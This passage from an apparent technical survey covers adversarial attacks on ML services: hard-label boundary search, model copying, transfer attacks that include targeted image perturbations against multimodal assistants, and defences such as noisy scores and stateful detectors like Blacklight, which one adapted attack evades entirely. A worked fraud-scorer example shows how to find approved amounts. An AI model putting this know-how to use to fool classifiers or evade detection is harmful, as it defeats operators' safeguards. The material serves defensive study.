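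- Among enough random sign directions, at least one will match the gradient to any chosen degree. The number that guarantees this grows exponentially with the number of colour values.
- RayS moves towards the signs that the fast gradient sign method would use, apart from an error that accumulates over its levels.
- DPAttack's starting direction agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, provided that the image's patterns are informative enough about the model.
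- After any given number of queries, refining along runs agrees with the gradient on average at least as well as repeatedly halving the image.
- Refining along runs also takes fewer queries overall if each stretch of the gradient with a uniform sign touches only a few runs.

The second theorem matters most for an operator who hopes to be safe by withholding scores. It means a client who sees only hard labels can, with enough queries, approach the step that a white-box attacker computes directly. But the proofs rely on simplifications, such as a boundary that is flat near the image, and only measurements can show how many queries a particular service will withstand.

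### Success rates on known models

Liu and colleagues ran each method on 200 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 0.05. The table shows the share of photographs on which each method fooled ResNet-50. The DPAttack result is for the version that picks its block size.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
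| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

DPAttack's lead is largest when few queries are allowed. With 50 queries it succeeded on 110 of the 200 photographs, compared with 45 for ADBA. With 1,000 queries the difference was eight photographs.

The comparison may be unfair to HopSkipJump at the larger budgets. Its default setting estimates slopes from batches of 100 probes, which rules out any success within 50 queries, so Liu and colleagues tuned the batch size for small budgets. Small batches give poor slope estimates, which could partly explain why HopSkipJump was still at 21% after 5,000 queries.

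Success also depends heavily on the model. DPAttack's success rate on six other ImageNet classifiers ranged from 18.5% to 65% with 50 queries and from 62% to 91% with 500 queries. On a model trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, DPAttack reached 48.5% within 1,000 queries, compared with 45% for ADBA.

The success rate depends just as much on the size of the change that the researchers allow, so it means little without that limit. On the same robust model, DPAttack succeeded on 27% of photographs with a limit of 0.03 and on 86.5% with a limit of 0.1. On ResNet-50, a limit of 5 in the ℓ₂ norm reduced DPAttack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.5% to 44.5%. This limit is much stricter, since changing every colour value by 0.05 produces an ℓ₂ size of about 19.

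### Tests on commercial image services

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial services that label the contents of images. Because queries cost money, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA. The table shows the success rates, with the average number of queries per successful search in brackets.

| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
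|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |

The version of DPAttack with a fixed block size sometimes needed even fewer queries. Its median ranged from 4 to 22 queries, depending on the service and the limit, although it succeeded somewhat less often at the smaller limit.

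Rate limits are poorly suited to stopping attacks that need so few queries. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account allows 50 searches of 20 queries each, and a limit low enough to stop one such search would also shut out most ordinary clients. An operator would therefore have to recognise that the queries are related, which is the purpose of stateful detection.

The 100% success rates are less precise than they appear. Liu and colleagues do not say how many photographs they sent to each service. They used 200 in their main experiments, but the rates for the services are all whole percentages, which would also fit 100. If they sent 100, a service that resisted 3% of attacks on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of resisting none of them.

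The attacks were also untargeted, so any change in the top label counted as a success. A labelling service can have many overlapping labels for one photograph, and a switch from "dog" to "pet" would be of little use to an attacker. These overlapping labels might be one reason the commercial services looked easier to fool than ResNet-50.

### Choosing the wrong label in advance

Forcing a particular wrong label takes far more queries. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a randomly chosen target class for each and a limit of 0.2. Their method succeeded on 24.6% of photographs within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the same type of model, DenseNet-121, untargeted DPAttack had a 98.5% success rate within 1,000 queries with a limit of only 0.05.

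The main difficulty is finding any direction that leads to the target class. Yuan and colleagues used the signs of the difference between the original photograph and another one as a direction, and followed it to see whether the target label appeared. It appeared for 0.5% of directions based on a photograph from some other class, and for 10% of those based on a photograph from the target class. RayS, which starts without a photograph from the target class, never succeeded on ImageNet within 5,000 queries.

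GuidedRay makes many altered copies of a photograph from the target class, for example by rotating or cropping it, and uses one query to test the direction given by each copy. Once a direction produces the target label, the method shortens the distance in the same way as RayS. Its success rate within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when the attacker had 30 photographs from the target class instead of one.

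The number of classes also affects how often an attack succeeds. With one target photograph, a limit of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81% of images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but on only 30.4% of images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and images of the same size. Attackers of a fraud scorer with two labels don't have this difficulty, but they face other constraints.

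### Payments and programs that must still work

Small changes to a photograph's colour values still leave a usable photograph, but an altered payment must remain possible and worthwhile. In the fraud example, the search first moved towards a negative delivery distance. If the serving API rejected negative distances, that search would end at (4, 0), where the score is still 2, so the service would block a $400 order at any distance.

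The attacker could instead search towards a real payment, such as payment B, for $100 with delivery 1,000 kilometres away. This search crosses the boundary after 2.43 units, and probes from there still reveal the boundary's slope. But the nearest crossing may be useless if the fraudster can collect goods only at an address 2,000 kilometres away. The amount is then the only feature left to change, and it has to fall from $400 to under $67.

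On a payment service, each query is also an attempted payment. Five of the ten halvings in the example returned "blocked", which would mean five declines on stolen cards. To locate the boundary to within 0.006 units, the attacker would have to find an address to within 6 kilometres. An attack that takes 20 queries on an image service could therefore take weeks on a payment service, or fail because the attacker runs out of cards.

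Researchers have begun to adapt hard-label search to records of this kind. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that changes one feature at a time until the label flips, then finds the boundary by binary search. The attack then moves features back towards their original values for as long as the label stays wrong. After each change, it adjusts the record so that whole numbers stay whole, categories stay valid and values stay within permitted ranges.

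They report targeted success rates of 95% to 100% for eight models on five public datasets, including one on credit card approval. Their table of earlier results for that dataset includes black-box attacks that succeeded in 32% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Records evidently offer no general protection against boundary search, and because they have far fewer features than an image has colour values, an attacker has fewer directions to try.

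The reported efficiency is harder to interpret. Kazoom and colleagues allow at most ten iterations, but an iteration can involve more than one query, so this figure is not comparable with Liu and colleagues' query counts. Kazoom and colleagues also choose which features to change using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. SHAP normally needs the model's numerical output for many altered inputs. A client who receives only hard labels does not have this output and would need to rank the features another way, perhaps with a substitute model.

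A real attacker also needs more than valid values. Kazoom and colleagues mention a more general formulation, where the attacker weighs the cost of a change against the benefit of the resulting decision. This suits fraud better than a limit on distance, because a fraudster would make a large change that costs nothing but refuse a small one that means losing the goods.

Attackers have less freedom to alter malicious programs than images. Changing arbitrary bytes usually breaks a program, so an attacker can use only changes that preserve what it does, and must check that each altered version still runs. This rules out many of the changes that help attackers find evasive images with few queries, so success rates on photographs are a poor guide to how often a malware classifier would fail.

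## Evasion with a substitute model

An attacker can do most of the search for an adversarial example offline, using a substitute model that locally imitates the one behind the serving API. The attacker obtains or trains the substitute, crafts an adversarial example on it, and sends the finished input to the service. The attacker can query the substitute without limit and compute its gradients directly instead of estimating them from responses. Whether the input fools the service depends on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

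The substitute may be a public model trained for a similar task, in which case the attacker doesn't need to query the service. Otherwise the attacker has to copy the service's model by querying it. If that model is simple, the copy can be exact.

### Copying the fraud scorer with three queries

Suppose the fraud scorer reports a probability of fraud instead of the raw score s:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

A model of this form is called a logistic regression. Rearranging the formula gives log(p/(1 − p)) = s, so a client who receives p can recover s. Each query then yields one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, and three queries are enough to solve for all of them.

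| Query (x₁, x₂) | p returned | log(p/(1 − p)) | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0000454 | −10 | The constant is −10 |
| (1, 0) | 0.000911 | −7 | The weight of the amount is −7 + 10 = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00247 | −6 | The weight of the distance is −6 + 10 = 4 |

A real service might reject an order for $0, but any three payments that don't lie on one straight line would work. With d features there are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries suffice. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the client can send them all in one batch.

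Tramèr and colleagues copied two-class models in this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every test input. At Google's minimum price at the time, each copy would have cost less than $0.10. A model with c classes and d features has c sets of weights and takes up to c(d + 1) queries to copy. Copying an Amazon-hosted model that recognised the ten handwritten digits from 64 features took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

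A fraudster who has the formula can plan offline. The largest order that the scorer accepts is about $66 with delivery 2,000 kilometres away, $200 at 1,000 kilometres and $266 at 500 kilometres. With hard labels, finding a single crossing and the slope around it took 14 queries. But the three-query shortcut works only if the client sees p to several decimal places, which a person paying with a stolen card does not see.

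### Approximate copies

When a service returns only hard labels, the attacker has no equations to solve but can train a new model on queried inputs and their returned labels. Tramèr and colleagues got good results by querying a few random inputs, training a first copy, and then repeatedly querying the inputs for which the current copy's predictions were least certain and retraining. For two-class linear models, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries, about twenty times as many as equation solving required.

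Neural networks are harder to copy, even with scores. Their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to fit the copy gradually, as in ordinary training, and the result may differ from the original. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 parameters, a copy based on 2,225 queries agreed with the original on 97.2% of randomly chosen inputs, and one based on 11,125 queries agreed on 99.99%. With hard labels alone, reaching about 98% agreement with similar networks took 108,200 queries on average.

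An evasion attack can work with a much rougher copy of the target model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes to learn roughly where the target's decision boundaries lie. According to Tramèr and colleagues, these substitutes agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs. The attacker starts with a small set of realistic inputs, such as ten images of each digit, has the service label them, and trains a first substitute on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to find a direction in which the output changes quickly for each image, and takes a step in that direction to create a new image for the service to label. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. Images of random noise did not work as training data, probably because they look nothing like real inputs.

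A deep-learning model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples made with a substitute model. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% after 800 queries to each, although the substitutes were simple logistic regressions. Papernot and colleagues also found that the attack evaded earlier defences that made adversarial examples harder to compute on the protected model, because the attacker computes them on the substitute.

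Rate limits slow the copying of a model, but attackers can partly compensate by choosing their queries carefully. Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2018), in *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls*, copied a commercial service that labels text as subjective or objective and allows 1,000 free calls a day. They trained one copy on 1,107 random tweets and another on 100 random tweets plus 1,007 that an earlier copy had been uncertain about. The first copy disagreed with the service on 31 of 100 test tweets, and the second on 19. Including the test tweets, the second copy took 1,207 calls, or two days on one free account. A copy trained on 5,000 tweets still disagreed on about 13%. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often evasion based on these copies succeeded, because they had no independent record of the correct labels.

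### Why adversarial examples transfer

Suppose the attacker knows only that the fraud scorer blocks payment A and accepts payment B, and has arrived at this copy:

ŝ = 5x₁ + 2x₂ − 9

The copy scores A at 5 and B at −2, so it labels both correctly even though its weights are wrong. The shortest path from payment A to the copy's boundary ends at an order for $114 with delivery 1,655 kilometres away. The real scorer gives this order 0.03 and blocks it. If the attacker goes 10% further in the same direction, to $105 and 1,621 kilometres, the real score is −0.36 and the service accepts the payment.

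The attack works because both models give positive weights to both features, so lowering either feature lowers both scores. Now let a linear model have weights w₁ to w_d, and let the attacker change every feature by ε against the sign of the copy's weight. If the copy has the right sign for features that carry a share a of the total absolute weight, the real score changes by

−ε(2a − 1)(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

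If all the signs are right, the attacker gets the full effect of a white-box attack. With a = 0.75 the effect is half as large, and with a = 0.5 it disappears.

Against a neural network, an attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights, and the gradient varies from one input to the next. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the target's, as expected of models that have learned similar boundaries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes transfer between models trained with different learning techniques as well as between models trained with the same one.

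Transfer fails when an adversarial example exploits a peculiarity of the substitute. Many recent methods therefore look for examples whose neighbours also fool the substitute, so that a small difference between the models does not matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, derive an upper limit on the adversarial loss that such an example can be expected to have on the target. This loss is lower the more confidently the model is wrong. The limit is the sum of three terms:

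- the loss on the substitute
- a measure of how much that loss and its gradient vary nearby
- the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood

An attacker can reduce the first two terms offline, but needs a better substitute model to reduce the third. The third term may also be so large that the limit guarantees nothing, and then the only way to learn how often transfer succeeds is by experiment.

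### Where transfer weakens

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used ResNet-50 as the only substitute model to alter 1,000 photographs, then tested the altered photographs on other image classifiers. The perturbation limit was 16/255, or about 0.063, in the ℓ∞ norm. The table shows the success rates of untargeted and targeted attacks.

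| Target model | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself | 99.3% | 90.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.9% | 28.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 89.6% | 7.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 71.4% | 4.0% |
| ViT-B | 60.2% | 3.4% |

The first four are convolutional networks, which build up a representation of a picture from small neighbourhoods. ViT-B is a transformer, which relates patches from across the whole picture. Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop with a different method. The examples they made on ResNet-50 fooled the closely related ResNet-101 99.9% of the time, but a transformer only 48.7%. They attribute such drops to differences in which parts of a picture the models rely on.

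Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. Many directions lead out of the correct class, but an input can reach a chosen class on both models only where their regions for that class overlap. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) raised the success rate of a basic targeted attack transferred from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer from 0.6% to 3.7%, so about 96% of attempts still failed.

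The gradient-guided attack in the table also worked on commercial multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text. With three substitutes combined, it reduced the average share of pictures classified correctly from 79% to 48% across five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The 52% error rate on altered pictures considerably overstates the attack's effect, because the models had already misclassified 21% of the originals.

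### Transfer to commercial image services

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) avoids this problem by counting only photographs that the service classified correctly before the attack. With one vision transformer as the substitute, 86% of the altered photographs fooled Baidu's image service and 80% fooled Alibaba's. Each rate is based on 50 photographs, so the true rate for Baidu could plausibly be from about 74% to 93%.

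The DPAttack search in the previous section succeeded on 90% of photographs at Baidu, with an average of 20 queries per success. The two experiments may have used different photographs and limits, so they cannot show which method is better. But they suggest that an attacker with a good public substitute can succeed about as often with one query as with twenty.

Overlapping labels may inflate these rates too, since Baidu's service recognises more than 100,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues tested 60 photographs on it and, because of this overlap, also applied a stricter criterion, under which the correct label must drop out of the top five. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports both measures for three commercial services. Its best method had an average success rate of 87.6% on the top-label measure and 71.9% on the top-five measure.

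### Attacks guided by a model's answers

Public substitutes may rely on different parts of a picture than a commercial model does. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, try to correct for this difference with a method called VISTA. It covers one patch of the picture at a time, measures how much a multimodal model's description changes, and then concentrates the perturbation on the patches that change the description most. The attacker computes the perturbation with eight public image models, so the commercial model's gradients are never needed.

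VISTA can query either the model under attack (the victim) or a proxy, an openly available model that runs on the attacker's own computer. With 40 patches, it makes 121 queries per image, three about each patch and one about the whole picture. Querying the victim costs about $0.15 per image for GPT-5 and $0.21 for Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the proxy uses only the attacker's computing time, and the victim receives no queries until the finished picture is ready.

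The attacks are targeted. For each of 100 pictures, the goal was to make the victim describe a different, randomly chosen picture. The table compares both versions of VISTA with FOA-Attack and M-Attack, two earlier methods that use public substitutes without asking any model questions.

| Method | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, asking the victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
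| VISTA, asking a proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |

These rates are far above the targeted results for image classifiers, partly because the test for success is easier to meet. Another language model scored the similarity between the victim's descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen one from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.3 counted as success. The rates for VISTA with the victim's answers fall to 69%, 59% and 31% at a threshold of 0.5, and to 45%, 40% and 11% at 0.7.

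Human judgments support the low threshold. Three people who judged 300 of the victims' answers without seeing the scores agreed with the automatic verdict 94% of the time. But GPT-5 mentioned all three keywords of the chosen picture in only 22% of cases, even when the questions came from VISTA. The attack usually conveys the gist of the chosen picture, but an attacker who needs a particular detail in the answer is likely to succeed much less often.

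Asking a model questions made little difference against GPT-5 and Gemini, where earlier methods already did about as well. Against Claude, using the proxy's answers raised the success rate from FOA-Attack's 20% to 64%, and asking Claude itself raised it to 70%. The test used only 100 pictures, so the last six points could be chance.

The table uses a limit of 16/255. At half that limit, VISTA using the victim's answers still succeeded on 82% of pictures against GPT-5, but on 46% against Gemini and 5% against Claude.

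An attacker can deliver the result without a serving API. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 finished pictures by hand through the three companies' ordinary web pages and report a 92% success rate. The proxy version averaged 79% in the main test, so they may have chosen pictures that had already worked.

### What query limits and open access change

A limit of 1,000 queries a day does not stop a transfer attack that needs only one. Stateful detection is also little help, because the service receives a single picture with no similar ones before it. Transfer can even work against a model that has no API. If an operator scores stored records once a night, for example, an attacker can get an altered record into the batch without ever receiving a response from the model.

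An attacker without access to the target service cannot test a picture before using it. If a method transfers one time in five, as FOA-Attack did with Claude, an untested picture will fail four times out of five. If the attacker can first test ten pictures from an ordinary account, and any working picture will do, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, provided that the outcomes are independent. Ten queries are well within any practical limit, although the same test would cost far more on a payment service.

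Access to the live service also lets the attacker fix an example that almost works. *DP-TRAE* (2025) crafts a perturbation on a substitute and then refines it with a limited number of live queries. On Baidu's service, it pushed the original labels out of the top three for 46 of 50 images, and the service misclassified many of these before the attack reached its query limit. In these cases, most of the attack's effect came from the substitute and the rest from the live queries.

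Closing the interface therefore protects an operator less when attackers can find good substitutes elsewhere. Attackers of image services can, because anyone can download strong image models. An operator who builds on one of these models probably makes transfer easier, since attacks transfer best between closely related models. A bank's fraud scorer is trained on payment records that outsiders don't have, and its features may also be secret. An attacker would probably have to build the substitute from the scorer's outputs, so restricting those outputs should protect the bank more than it protects an image service.

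## Defences at the query interface

An operator can control who sends queries, how much each response reveals and how the service reacts to a suspicious series of queries. It can also deploy a more robust model behind the API. All of these measures make the service worse for honest clients in some way, and most stop only some attacks.

### Accounts and the price of a blocked query

Authentication removes an attacker's anonymity by letting the operator link queries to an account, which it can then limit or close. It also requires honest clients to sign up. An attacker can continue by opening more accounts. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that SEAT, a system for detecting model copying, could force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. The difficulty of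 creating that many depends on what the operator requires for each account.

A simple rate limit treats all queries alike, but attackers don't pay the same price for all of them. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query "flagged" if the model puts it in the class the attacker wants to avoid, such as "blocked". A flagged query may get a card cancelled or an account suspended, while an unflagged one costs little. They write the cost of an attack as

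cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged the additional cost of a flagged one. The table shows how many queries of each kind five attacks needed to reach a fixed perturbation size on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | ℓ₂ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
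| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Opt needs more than twice as many queries as the Boundary Attack, but only 29% more flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also built a version of Opt that makes fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, although it makes more queries in total. Ranking attacks by total queries can therefore give the wrong order for a service that penalises flagged queries.

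Reducing flagged queries can be expensive. A modified HopSkipJump made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer of them, but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. The modification is probably worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that such attacks can make millions of unflagged queries, which also cost money, for every hundred flagged ones. The formula includes the cost of an unflagged query as c₀, but Debenedetti and colleagues often set it to zero in their analysis. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

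Attackers have a larger share of their queries flagged than honest clients do, so an operator can set a separate limit on flagged queries. Suppose a payment service flags 0.5% of honest payments and allows each client 20 flagged payments a day. A client who sends 1,000 honest payments a day can expect about 5 to be flagged and will almost never reach the limit. An attacker who has half of all queries flagged will reach it after about 40 queries. The limit works less well when the client is a shop, because one fraudulent customer could use it up for everyone else. It would also come too late to stop the fastest attacks on image services, which needed about 20 queries.

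### Labels and rounded scores

If a service returns only hard labels, without scores, attackers can't directly see how the score changes as they alter an input. They can still search for adversarial examples using the labels alone, or transfer examples built against another model. Withholding scores also prevents honest clients from setting their own thresholds or picking out borderline cases for manual review.

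Rounding the scores is a compromise between returning them in full and returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on equation-solving attacks, which use the scores to copy a model. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made from labels alone. For most decision trees, however, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the copying attack.

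Rounding does little against evasion because it hides the least near the decision boundary, where an attacker looking for an adversarial example makes most queries. Suppose the fraud scorer reports the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to two decimals. A payment with s = −10 gets the response 0.00, from which the client can infer only that s is below about −5.3. Near the boundary, p changes by about 0.25 for each unit of s, so a rounding error of 0.005 in p corresponds to an error of only 0.02 in s. If a client cuts the amount of a payment on the boundary by $10, the response falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so the client can still estimate the slope.

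### Noisy and misleading scores

Random noise makes it harder to compare two responses. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add a small random change to every input before the model processes it. Suppose the fraud scorer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each feature, equivalent to $20 and 200 kilometres. The score then varies with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.2 = 1, which hides the 0.3 change a client would otherwise see after cutting the amount by $10.

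A client can average the noise out by repeating queries. To measure the change between two queries with a standard error of 0.1, the client must repeat each query 200 times, making 400 queries instead of two. Qin and colleagues conclude from their theory that averaging has only a limited effect on their defence. But Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* that a determined attacker can recover a stable estimate by averaging or making more queries. Which view fits a particular service depends on whether its attackers can make the extra queries.

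The noise also has to be large. When it was the same size as the attacker's test steps, one of the attacks Qin and colleagues tried almost always succeeded. Larger noise makes the model less accurate for everyone, so Qin and colleagues also fine-tune the model on noisy inputs. In the fraud example, the service would block an honest payment with a score of −0.5 in 31% of attempts.

Noise can help fraudsters too. The original scorer always blocks a fraudulent payment with a score of 1, but the noisy one accepts it in 16% of attempts, so someone who submits it ten times has an 82% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomised defences can be less secure than deterministic ones, and advises against randomness, where possible, in defences meant to withstand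 white-box attackers.

A deterministic alternative is to return misleading scores while keeping the label. Javeri and colleagues choose the scores by solving

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

Here f is the true gap between the two most likely classes, and f̃ is the gap the client sees. The method makes the slope of f̃ point as far away from the slope of f as it can, while the reported probabilities p̃ differ from the true probabilities p by at most ξ in total. In the fraud scorer, a $10 cut might lower the true score from 4 to 3.7 while the reported score rose to 4.1. Repeating the query would give the same answer. The method keeps the most likely class the same, so labels stay as accurate as before, but a merchant who reviews the highest-scoring payments first might review the wrong ones.

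Score-altering defences need testing against attackers who know about them. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) adapted an attack to an earlier defence, AAA-sine, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own replacement held up better in their tests, but they acknowledge that it neither helps nor hinders defence against hard-label attacks, because it leaves every label unchanged.

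Operators can try to prevent copying by altering a language model's responses so that they are less useful for training another model. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied one such defence in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and found that whether it counted as effective depended on the assumed attacker's query budget, existing data and way of using the interface.

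### How Blacklight recognises related queries

Stateful detection looks for attacks across many queries. Someone searching for an adversarial example usually sends many nearly identical inputs, which honest clients rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the search itself. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a faster detector that compares each image with the recent queries of all clients, so switching accounts doesn't hide a match. It works in five steps:

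1. Blacklight sorts each colour value, a number from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. Most very small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and moves a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It converts each window into a hash, a number from which nobody can feasibly work out the original values. The calculation includes a secret random value called a salt.
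4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with stored ones. If it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them, Blacklight treats the query as part of an attack.

If two images differ in a single value after the first step, that value appears in at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average less than one of the 50 hashes in the fingerprint changes. Blacklight keeps the highest hashes, which selects the same windows from identical images, but nobody can predict which windows without the salt. If it picked 50 windows at random from each image instead, two copies of the same image would share fewer than one on average.

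Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, on average after 19 to 48 queries for the Boundary Attack and two to seven for the others. When the service rejected every detected query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Li and colleagues prefer rejecting queries to banning accounts, because with bans a single false alarm would lock an honest client out, while an attacker could use another account.

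One suggestion is to clear the stored query fingerprints every day or so. A million fingerprints take up only about 2 gigabytes, so many operators could keep them longer. Longer storage matters more now that some attacks need only a few dozen queries, which an attacker could spread across several clearings.

Adaptive attackers have since defeated similarity-based detectors. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted DPAttack to Blacklight, which had a 0% detection rate against the adapted version.

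Stateful detection sometimes flags honest clients' queries as attacks. Blacklight wrongly matched fewer than 0.1% of the test images at its default threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest queries. Hooda and colleagues proved limits on this trade-off. They also measured it for Blacklight and a similar detector on collections of up to a million images, and found that every increase in detection brought more false positives.

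Their theory also implies that the trade-off is worse when honest users' inputs resemble each other. This is a problem for a fraud scorer, since many customers may place $100 orders for delivery to the same city. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for images and left other kinds of data to future work.

### Adding the order of the scores

A fixed camera sends a stream of nearly identical images, which Blacklight can easily wrongly flag as an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second test to deal with this. Their detector groups similar queries. Once a group contains 15, the detector lists each query's score for the class predicted for the first query, in order of arrival. Scores for camera images should vary independently, but in an attack each score tends to be related to the ones before it,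 because the attacker bases new queries on earlier responses. The operator can use this test even if clients see only hard labels.

The detector uses the Ljung–Box test for correlation between successive values. If ρ is the correlation between each score and the next, the simplest version for n scores calculates

Q = n(n + 2)ρ² / (n − 1)

For 15 scores with ρ = 0.8, Q is 11.7, a value that unrelated scores would reach with a probability below 0.001. With ρ = 0.3, Q is 1.6, which unrelated scores would reach with a probability of about 0.2. The detector raises an alarm if this probability is below 0.025. The full test also includes correlations between scores that are further apart.

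Lee and colleagues report a true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for earlier detectors. These figures mix two datasets. The table shows averages over five attacks, with Blacklight at its default settings.

| Dataset | Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.00 |
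| ImageNet | Blacklight | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Lee and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The 0.06 is also an average, and the rate for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet was higher, at 0.09. All these rates are per query, measured on a stream that mixed attack queries with 7,000 harmless images. Lee and colleagues define the false positive rate inconsistently, once as the share of harmless queries that raise an alarm and once as the share of alarms that are false.

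Another experiment tested sequences of 50 queries. Each dataset had 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones, which consisted of random images, noisy copies of one image or successive camera images. The new detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. Blacklight also caught every attack, but raised alarms for 63% of the harmless sequences on ImageNet and 66% on CIFAR-10. Two thirds of the harmless sequences contained near-identical images, which are particularly hard for Blacklight to distinguish from attacks. When the images were random, it raised alarms for 18 of 100 sequences on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

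The new detector's main weakness is delay. It took an average of up to 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and up to 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack often needs fewer queries than that, so a fast attack could succeed before the detector identifies it. Processing time is less of a problem, at about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query.

### Ten attacks among 10,000 sequences

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10,000 query sequences a day, of which 10 are attacks, and that the published rates apply to whole sequences. With a false positive rate of 0.06, the 9,990 harmless sequences cause about 600 false alarms. If the detector catches all 10 attacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. With a rate of 0.42, it raises about 4,200 false alarms, and about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

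The experiment with whole sequences is a better guide to the new detector, but it was small. It produced no false alarms in 300 harmless sequences, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, the detector would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in eleven would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming that would take about 3,000 harmless sequences without a false alarm, and those sequences would have to resemble the service's own traffic.

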